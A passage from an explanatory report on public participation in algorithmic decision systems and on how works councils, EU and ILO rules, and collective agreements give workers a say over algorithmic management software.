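3. She looked at the resulting models and picked the one that best expressed her beliefs, a step that Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, also describe.
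4. For each new donation, everyone's models ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combined the rankings into recommendations for staff.

The Borda count gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose five models each rank a nearby church, a shelter slightly further away and a food pantry across town in the poorest district. In each ranking, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

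| Models | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | Church | Shelter | Pantry |
| Two models | Pantry | Shelter | Church |
| One model | Shelter | Pantry | Church |

The shelter wins with 6 points, ahead of the pantry with 5 and the church with 4, even though only one model ranked it first. But if the two models that ranked the pantry first count double, the pantry wins by 9 points to the shelter's 8. So someone has to decide how much each group's vote counts, a problem that weighted voting also raised in moral theory. The participants in Pittsburgh chose the weights themselves and gave the most weight to the charity's staff.

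Participants felt that their models represented them well. When the researchers ran the combined model on past donations, it chose needier recipients than the staff had, without making drives much longer. The exercise also revealed inconsistencies in how staff had made these decisions. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that repeated engagement can shape a system's results. However, the improvement in allocation was simulated, so it doesn't show that hungry people received more food. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes the outcome as a prototype.

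Standing models are practical because people can't vote a hundred times a day, as a researcher quoted in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) points out. But a model keeps voting the same way after the person it represents changes her mind, or after conditions change, unless somebody asks her again. The charity also had an easier task than a landlord or a welfare office would have, because everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it.

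### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016 to score reports of suspected child neglect from 1 to 20. The score draws on public records and helps hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator. Before the launch, the county met with community groups and published an ethics review it had commissioned from two outside academics. Staff kept the final decision, although the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides the score.

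Brown and colleagues (2019), two of whom had led the development of the county's tool, later held workshops about tools of this kind with 83 parents, agency employees and service providers. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the child-welfare system itself, and they wanted more openness and clearer communication.

Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked 35 people who had been through the system or worked in it whether agencies should use such tools at all. Participants worried that scores would reinforce existing problems. They proposed using data to support families instead, and suggested changes that needed little or no technology. These requests went well beyond better explanations. The county kept its screening tool. The workshops were research projects, so the county had never committed to acting on them.

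As in Amsterdam, people didn't separate the software from the agency using it. A parent who fears that an investigator will take her child gains little from learning how the score works. An agency that asks only about the score will therefore get many answers it considers off topic, and may wrongly conclude that people misunderstood the question.

### Separating effects from opinions

| Consultation | What participants changed | What researchers or officials measured |
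|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Age and some other variables came out | Wrongful flags by group among real applicants |
| Kidney allocation | Helped defeat a formula based only on life-years | Real transplant chances by race, before and after |
| WeBuildAI | Built the models that ranked recipients | Simulated donations; participants' opinions |
| Child-welfare workshops | No change to a tool that the studies report | Participants' opinions |

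Only the first two cases have data on what happened to affected people, and those data cover the whole system, not just the part that consultation changed. Amsterdam could have isolated that part with little effort by training one model with the variables the Participation Council opposed and one without them, then running both on the same old applications. The comparison would have shown whether the council's advice reduced wrongful flags. Even if it did not, the council's objection to using age might still be right, since treating people as suspects because of their age can be unfair even when it makes a model more accurate.

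### How much participants usually get to change

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on AI projects that described themselves as participatory, and interviewed 12 of the researchers.

| What participants could influence | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface, such as how the system explains its output | 80 |
| The model, including its features, its objective or the decision threshold | 8 |
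| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

At most a tenth of these projects would therefore have given an applicant a chance to object to a landlord's 9% threshold. Most of the projects that asked for people's preferences asked only once, and only three involved community members from beginning to end. Project leaders nearly always chose whom to invite. One interviewee admitted starting with the people who were easiest to contact, which left out the people the project was supposed to benefit.

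The zero in the last row is partly due to how the researchers selected papers. A team that consults people and then abandons its system is unlikely to publish a paper about designing it. Smart Check shows that deployers sometimes abandon a system, although the city made that decision, not the people it consulted.

Mushkani's newer survey, *Voices in the Loop* (2026), catalogued 131 projects. People took part in formulating the problem in 85 of them, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in only 9. The figure of 85 seems much more encouraging than what Delgado and colleagues found, but Mushkani included a project only if public documents described some way for participants to influence decisions, which excluded much of the superficial consultation in the earlier survey. People can also take part in formulating a problem without being able to change the project's aim. For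 example, a landlord could invite tenants to discuss how to reduce unpaid rent and then buy a scoring system regardless of what they said.

The two surveys don't show that participants gained power between 2023 and 2026. Mushkani warns against treating the figures as estimates of how common each practice is. Mushkani's catalogue includes the 95 projects that Magana Arango and Shilton had collected, so the two surveys aren't independent. Magana Arango and Shilton looked for varied examples, not typical ones, and found much detail about methods for only 57 of the 95. They also found that some governments' consultation records disappeared from the web after a change of leadership, as when Colombia's AI policy site went offline under a new administration.

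### Consultation for show

Sloane and colleagues gave the best-known warning about "participation washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They distinguish three kinds of participation, summarised in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026). People participate as workers when they label data or improve a system just by using it, often for little or no pay. In consultation, they give their views on particular features at short events. In participation as justice, communities help direct the work through a long partnership. An organisation can use the first two kinds and advertise them as the third.

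*Power to the People?* (2022) connects this charge to colonial history. British colonial governments ruled through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' participation, while local people still had to obey colonial rules. The comparison is extreme for a workshop about an app, but a company can claim legitimacy in a similar way. If it can say it consulted tenants, it has an answer for critics even if it ignored everything the tenants said.

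Some researchers reply that a little participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours, and that getting closer to something still counted as a win. This is true if those two hours fix a confusing letter without burdening anyone, but not if they help a harmful system get approval it would otherwise have been denied, or take up time that people could have spent organising against it. Another interviewee described being "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course.

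Robinson argues that critics of AI spend too much time on ideals, and that real democratic processes are messy and leave everyone partly dissatisfied. His defence is stronger because it rests on a case where the rules did change. The kidney network could make this argument because it had published its proposals and simulated who would lose, and patients had votes on its board. A company that holds one workshop and publishes nothing can't make the same argument.

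The difference would be easier to check if deployers kept records. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger" that would record people's contributions and how those contributions were used, even when a system passes from one supplier to another. Mushkani wants projects to state who took part, which decisions they influenced and how. For Smart Check, an entry might read: "March 2022: Participation Council advises stopping. City removes age and continues." Readers could see which request the city granted and which it refused.

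A record makes it harder for a deployer to refuse, particularly if the deployer must give its reasons, though it can't force the deployer to agree. It also helps prevent others from mistaking the presence of the people consulted for consent. The Participation Council did this without a ledger by putting its opposition in writing and withdrawing after six months, so the city could not honestly claim that benefit recipients had endorsed the model.

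## Works councils and collective bargaining over algorithmic management

Amsterdam's Participation Council could tell the city to stop Smart Check, but the city was free to continue. Employees in some countries have more power, because their representatives can hold up new software until the employer agrees with them on how to use it, or negotiate a contract that a court will enforce. This software is used for algorithmic management, which means assigning, monitoring, evaluating, paying or disciplining workers, and it has spread well beyond delivery apps. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized EU companies and somewhat larger ones. Of these, 42% used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

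### What a German works council can refuse

Employees at any private German workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The council is separate from a trade union and can't call a strike, but the Works Constitution Act requires employers to get its consent on certain matters, including the introduction and use of technical devices "designed to" monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

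Germany's Federal Labour Court has long read those words to cover any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In 2016 it applied them to the comment function on a blood donation service's Facebook page, because donors could use it to complain about particular staff. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so on this reading the right covers much of it.

A dispute over a new system runs roughly like this:

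1. The employer tells the council what it plans. Since 2021 the Act has mentioned AI expressly, and a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's cost.
2. The two sides negotiate a works agreement, which binds the employer and gives staff rights they can enforce.
3. If they can't agree, either side can go to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints half the members, and a neutral chair votes only if those members are deadlocked.
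4. The committee's decision replaces the agreement. A court can overturn it if the committee went beyond its discretion.

If the employer installs the system without going through these steps, the council can ask a court to stop it. The committee can approve a system over the council's objections, but the employer can't go ahead after only consulting the council.

The committee's powers are limited too, because even an agreement that binds both sides can't override certain individual rights. One committee let an insurance company record and compare how much work each claims handler did throughout the day. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck this down because such constant surveillance violated the employees' right to privacy.

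The consent right also has gaps. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. The tool might still have changed their jobs, but it didn't monitor them. Other parts of the Act give councils consent over working hours and performance-related pay, which helps where software sets shifts or bonuses. On dismissals, though, the employer only has to hear the council first, so a council can stop managers from ranking staff by software more easily than it can prevent a dismissal.

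Many workers can't use any of this. In Germany, fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces have a works council, according to the Institute for Employment Research's establishment survey. Those that do are mostly larger, so they employ a much bigger share of workers, though still a minority.

### The EU directive on platform work

Couriers and ride-hailing drivers often have no works council, and many have no recognised employer. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 deals with both problems. If a platform controls how somebody works, the law presumes that she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Directive also regulates the software directly:

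- **Information.** A platform must tell workers which systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what the main parameters are and how much each one counts. Workers' representatives get a more detailed account.
- **Forbidden data.** It may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state, or their private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union.
- **Human decisions.** Only a person may suspend an account or end a contract. Whoever oversees the system must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.
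- **Review.** A suspended worker must get written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.
- **Consultation.** The platform must consult workers' representatives before it introduces such a system or changes it substantially. If it has more than 250 workers in the country, it must also pay for their expert, within reason.

The protection for reviewers matters because a reviewer who fears for her job has a reason to avoid looking at explanations. In Chan's lending experiment, people avoided explanations that might have cost them a bonus, and losing a job is worse. But the Directive can't stop a platform from hiring reviewers who agree with the software out of habit.

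Self-employed couriers get most of the rights to information and review, but the duty to consult covers only employees' representatives. A platform that successfully defends its couriers' self-employed status therefore does not have to consult them about its algorithm.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the Directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The delay in those two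 countries is a little surprising, given their strong traditions of worker representation.

The delay matters because a worker generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. A courier in Berlin whose account the software suspends this week can use the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did, but she can't demand the Directive's written reasons or two-week review. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, but the couriers don't get the money. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports warnings from unions that some governments plan to use implementation to weaken existing labour law.

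### A treaty and a law still to come

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions set labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among the opponents and the United Kingdom among the abstainers.

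The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers whether or not the law treats them as employees. Governments that ratify it must respect these workers' right to bargain collectively. Platforms must tell workers and their organisations about automated systems that monitor or evaluate work, and how these systems affect working conditions. On request, a worker can get a written explanation of a significant decision that harms her, and a review if the platform has withheld her pay or suspended her.

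The Convention's wording gives governments a lot of discretion. They have to ensure "appropriate" human involvement, take employment status into account, and protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. The Convention doesn't require a platform to consult anyone before it changes an algorithm. The negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation that would have given more detail. The Convention also doesn't bind anyone yet. It comes into force a year after two countries have ratified it, so June 2027 was the earliest possible date, and it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

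The Directive and the treaty apply only to platform work. The AI Act covers some ordinary workplaces but not software that falls outside its definition of AI. The GDPR covers personal data, but as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can handle data properly and still set unreasonable targets. For example, a warehouse picker whose records are already accurate cannot challenge an impossible quota by asking for them to be corrected.

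The European Commission plans to fill this gap with a Quality Jobs Act that would include a chapter on algorithmic management. It had not published the text by the end of November 2026, when the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, was hoping for adoption in early December. Even after the Commission adopts the proposal, the European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on it, so workers outside the platforms are probably years away from using it.

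| Source of the right | Who can use it | What they get | Can they block a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Works Constitution Act | Works councils | Consent over software capable of monitoring staff | Yes, unless a conciliation committee overrules them |
| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers and their representatives | Information, human decisions on suspensions, review, consultation | No |
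| ILO Convention | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Information, explanation, review | No |
| Collective agreement | The workers it covers | Whatever the two sides agreed | Only if the agreement allows it |

### What negotiators have put in agreements

Unions and employers negotiated over software before the platforms existed. In 1975 Norway's main union confederation and employers' federation signed an agreement that required employers to explain planned computer systems to union representatives in plain language. It also allowed workers to elect "data stewards" to deal with these systems.

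The best-known recent example is the agreement Just Eat signed in December 2021 with Spain's two largest unions, CCOO and UGT, covering its employed couriers. It entitles the couriers' representatives to know what data the company's algorithms use to organise work, such as contract type, hours and previous deliveries. It also bars the algorithms from using data that could lead to discrimination, such as sex or nationality. Earlier that year, Spain had given works councils in every company a right to know the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or hiring. The agreement therefore overlaps with that law, though its named list of data makes compliance easier to check than a general right does.

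Other clauses limit what managers can do with the data. Spain's 2021 agreement for banks gives employees the right not to be subject to decisions based only on automated variables, and lets them ask for a person to step in. In the United States, the Teamsters union's contract with the parcel company UPS bars managers from dismissing a driver solely on the basis of GPS data, unless the driver was dishonest. This clause is useful because the union can ask what other evidence the company has without needing to understand or audit the tracking system.

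Pay clauses can matter just as much, even if they never mention an algorithm. In 2020 an association of delivery platforms in Italy signed a contract with UGL, a relatively small union, that kept couriers self-employed and guaranteed them €10 an hour, but only for the time the platform estimated each delivery would take. If the software allowed 15 minutes and the trip took 24, the courier was entitled to €2.50, or €6.25 for each hour she actually worked. In 2021 Just Eat agreed with the larger unions to employ its Italian couriers and pay them by the hour. Bad estimates now cost the company money, which gives it a reason to fix them.

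The UGL contract also shows that a platform can pick a union that suits it. In 2021 a court in Florence found that Deliveroo had violated union rights by making couriers accept that contract to keep working. In a 2020 case brought by the larger unions, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's ranking software discriminated against couriers by giving them worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike.

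Nordic platform agreements have strengthened workers' position, mainly on pay and employment status, but have largely left control of the software to the companies. Foodora's couriers in Norway won an agreement in 2019 after a five-week strike, and it dealt mainly with wages and the cost of bicycles, clothing and phones. Denmark's first platform agreement, reached in 2018 between the cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F, made cleaners employees after 100 hours of work unless they chose otherwise.

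China has gone further towards bargaining over the algorithm itself. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery platforms had repeatedly cut the time limit for a three-kilometre trip, from an hour to 38 minutes in about two years. Couriers ran red lights to keep up. The following year the government told platforms not to base their targets on the strictest results the algorithm could produce, and to consult unions or worker representatives on rules for order allocation, piece rates and penalties. In 2023 Ele.me, one of the largest platforms, signed a nationwide collective contract that reportedly covered more than three million couriers. Its rival Meituan, which had held meetings with couriers about its algorithm, later said it would phase out deductions for late deliveries.

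If the platforms kept these promises, the changes affected more people than any other agreement described here. But Chinese law permits only one union organisation, which the Communist Party controls. In 2021 the police detained Chen Guojiang, a courier who had organised thousands of others through chat groups. Government pressure probably explains more of the platforms' concessions than the couriers' bargaining power does.

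The companies have published little that would let anyone find out whether couriers got better shifts or lost fewer accounts after these agreements.

### Why the power to refuse can change the design

An example shows why it matters whether the employer needs consent. Suppose a call centre can choose between two monitoring systems. The strict one times every pause and ranks staff individually. Its benefit to the employer is 100, and its harm to staff, through stress and lost privacy, is 60. The milder one reports only team averages. Its benefit to the employer is 80, and its harm to staff is 10.

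| System | Employer's gain | Staff's loss | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Milder | 80 | 10 | 70 |

An employer that only has to consult the works council will choose the strict system, because it gains 100 from that system and 80 from the milder one. If the council has to consent, the employer would need to compensate the staff by at least 60 for the strict system, leaving it with at most 40. It can do better with the milder system, which requires compensation of only 10 and so leaves it with up to 70. If the employer offers a pay rise or extra breaks worth 45 with the milder system, each side ends up 35 better off.

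This can work even if the council is wrong about the technology, as long as it knows how much its members would lose under the system, which they can tell it. But the result depends on the numbers. If the staff lost only 20 under the strict system, the combined gain would be 80, and the two sides would do best to install it and share the benefit.

### An experiment in three factories

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the OECD. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The researchers used a simulated algorithmic management system that they could alter to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how to design it and agreed on a version that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve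 the workers' jobs.

This is encouraging because it suggests that designs like the milder system in the example exist and that people on both sides can recognise them. However, it is easy to overstate. Aloisi and De Stefano say in their summary that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality, whereas Milanez reports that the participants thought it did. That is still an opinion, though a much better informed one than that of someone reading about a fictional bank customer.

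A simulation also can't show what happens after a few months of real use, when managers may have started disciplining staff with data that everyone had agreed to collect for planning, or raised targets because staff kept meeting them. Nobody in a simulation loses a bonus or a job. The firms were also German, so managers knew that the works council could refuse the real system. The discussions might go differently in a country where employers can ignore the works council. Milanez calls for studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The most useful addition would be a comparison group in which managers designed the system alone, to see how much worse their version was.

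### What managers report

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure was 81% in France, 78% in Germany and Spain, 76% in Italy and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include ordinary scheduling software, so the figures don't measure how many firms let an algorithm decide whom to discipline. Tools that penalise poor performance were much rarer, at 14% across all countries.

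Nearly two-thirds of managers who used algorithmic management tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common was unclear responsibility for wrong decisions (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's reasoning and inadequate protection of workers' health (27% each). Works councils that ask who is responsible for mistakes may therefore find that some managers share their concern.

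TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* says that 63% of firms reported consulting workers or their representatives, but that these firms mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is describing a survey finding, which matches the pattern in participatory AI projects, where a system's users are involved more often than the people it judges. A warehouse supervisor can say whether a dashboard is convenient, but she is less likely to know what it's like to have her own toilet breaks counted.

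TUAC also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions and a real part in introducing the tools. Worker influence may explain this, but employers who listen to staff probably also set more reasonable targets and hire enough people, and workers who already like their jobs may report more influence. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

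### Call centres and technology firms

Case studies show more directly how representatives use their power. A lot of this research is on call centres, because employers there timed calls and scored conversations decades before the term "algorithmic management" existed.

Virginia Doellgast, who studies labour relations at Cornell University, compared German and American call centres in *Disintegrating Democracy at Work* (2012). In German telecoms companies, works councils used their consent rights to restrict the monitoring of individuals and its use in discipline, and managers relied more on training and on workers' own judgement. American managers monitored and disciplined staff more intensively, even where staff had unions. But many of the German companies moved calls to subcontractors with weak unions or none, and the councils' success gave them another reason to do so.

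In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) found that worker representatives in both Germany and Norway negotiated limits on how managers used algorithmic management software. The Germans relied mainly on their right of consent, while the Norwegians made more use of data protection law and a tradition of cooperation. This suggests that a formal veto may not be essential if employers expect to keep dealing with a strong union.

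*Collective Voice and Worker Well-Being* (O'Brady and Doellgast, 2021) linked stronger union influence over performance monitoring to less emotional exhaustion among call centre staff. This fits with research by the EU agency Eurofound, cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, which associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Both findings are correlations, but the union study has the advantage of examining a specific practice that unions bargained over, not just whether a workplace had a union.

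Legal rights alone don't determine how well a council does. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares what works councils tried to do about AI tools in three German technology companies. Because the same law applied to all three, the comparison can show what else a council needs. Technical knowledge may be one such need. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) examines what each side in a German company knew when it introduced an algorithmic management system, and how differences in knowledge affected their power. A council that can't tell what a system records doesn't know what to refuse. The right to a paid expert should help, although experts who understand both machine learning and shift work are probably hard to find.

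### Natural experiments on workers' voice

Workplaces with strong unions or works councils tend to be large, old and profitable, and this alone can make worker voice look effective. Suppose 30% of staff in large firms and 50% in small ones suffer from stress, and that works councils make no difference to it. If 80% of the staff with a council work in large firms, 34% of them will be stressed. If only 20% of the staff without a council work in large firms, 46% of them will be. Firm size would explain the whole 12-point gap. Researchers can adjust for size, but they can't adjust for everything that makes a good employer.

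Changes in the law get around this by giving some firms worker representation for reasons unrelated to how well they treat people. Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. That year, the government dropped the requirement for smaller corporations founded after August but kept it for most existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared firms incorporated shortly before and shortly after the change. Having workers on the board had no effect on wages or on how firms divided their income between workers and owners. It also didn't deter investment, and may have increased it.

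Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found much the same in *Voice at Work*, which studied a 1991 Finnish law giving workers representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Job quality improved slightly at most, and workers were no less likely to quit. A later law that extended representation on the shop floor had similarly small effects. Interviews suggested that the representatives mostly helped the two sides share information and added little to workers' power.

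These studies concern company governance in general, and most of the decisions in them had nothing to do with software. But they are the best designed evidence in this area, and they should lower expectations of rights that don't require workers' consent. Workers with a third of the seats on a board can speak but can be outvoted, which is closer to consultation than to a works council's power over monitoring technology. In their review *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) found zero or small positive effects overall, and they offer as one explanation that the laws they examined mostly gave workers little authority.

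The consent right itself has no comparable test. Researchers could look for one in workplaces that grow past a legal size threshold, or in companies that install the same software in several countries. If Germany implements the Platform Work Directive years after Italy, the delay might at least let researchers compare couriers who work for the same platform under different rules.

### Whether bargaining slows useful tools

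Employers complain mainly about delays. A works council that objects to every update can hold up harmless software, and a conciliation committee can take months to form and decide.

Suppose the system in the call centre example will last three years. Six months of negotiation would use up a sixth of that time and reduce the combined gain from the milder system from 70 to about 58, which is still more than the 40 from introducing the strict system at once. The strict system would be the better choice only if negotiation lasted more than 15 months. But if the employer would have chosen the milder system anyway, the six months are wasted.

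The evidence on whether works councils hinder the adoption of technology is mixed. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) found that workplaces with a council had less digital technology than comparable ones without, except where many employees did physically demanding work. In those workplaces, councils encouraged it. Councils seem to be judging which technology helps staff more than resisting technology in general. In the OECD survey, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers in the European countries and Japan gave for not adopting algorithmic management. Yet German firms used it about as often as Spanish and Italian ones. These national averages are crude, but they make it hard to argue that works councils have kept such software out of Germany.

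The right is also meant to cause some delay. Michigan began issuing automatic fraud findings without an examiner's review and spent years undoing them. A body with the power to ask for a trial period might have saved the state money. Agreements can shorten the delay for harmless tools by setting a general framework in advance, so that only systems that score or rank people need separate negotiation.

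### People outside the bargain

Collective bargaining most helps people who already have a job and an organisation that represents them. In the United States, only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union.

Job applicants can't vote for a works council, but the council may have some power over how the employer judges them. In Germany, an employer needs the council's consent for its guidelines on selecting new hires, and since 2021 the law has expressly covered guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. A council could use this right to block a personality test like the one used to reject Kyle Behm. It might not make the effort, though, because the people who elect it already work there.

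The interests of existing staff and job applicants may even conflict. German works councils can insist that an employer advertise vacancies internally first, which suits existing staff better than outsiders. A council might also accept software that scores applicants in return for a promise that managers won't use it on employees. The employer and staff could both gain from such a deal even if applicants lost more than the two gained together. Established couriers might similarly ask for an algorithm that gives the best shifts to those with the longest service.

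This is a reason to apply discrimination law and audits to any agreement between the employer and employees. It doesn't justify taking consent rights away from employees, since an employer who decides alone has no more reason to consider the applicants' loss. A union could also represent applicants' interests if many of its members expect to change jobs often, as musicians and construction workers do.

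Subcontracted workers are another group left out. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses German food delivery, where some couriers work for a subcontractor and not for the platform whose app they use. Even if those couriers elect a works council, it has to negotiate with a small firm that doesn't control the algorithm. Mary Louis had the same problem when her landlord couldn't change SafeRent's formula. Germany's upper house has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, which would let a works council negotiate with the company that controls the algorithm.

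For people who are genuinely self-employed, competition law has been the main obstacle, because an agreement among independent businesses on what to charge can count as price fixing. The Danish competition authority objected on these grounds in 2020 to the platform Hilfr's minimum fees for freelance cleaners, and Hilfr dropped the fees. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines saying it would not apply these rules to collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone and are in a position comparable to employees. Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 went further and gave ride-hailing drivers a right to form unions and bargain without becoming employees. Drivers there could demand a say in how the companies deactivate accounts if enough of them join the same union, though they never meet at a workplace and may be competing for the same rides.
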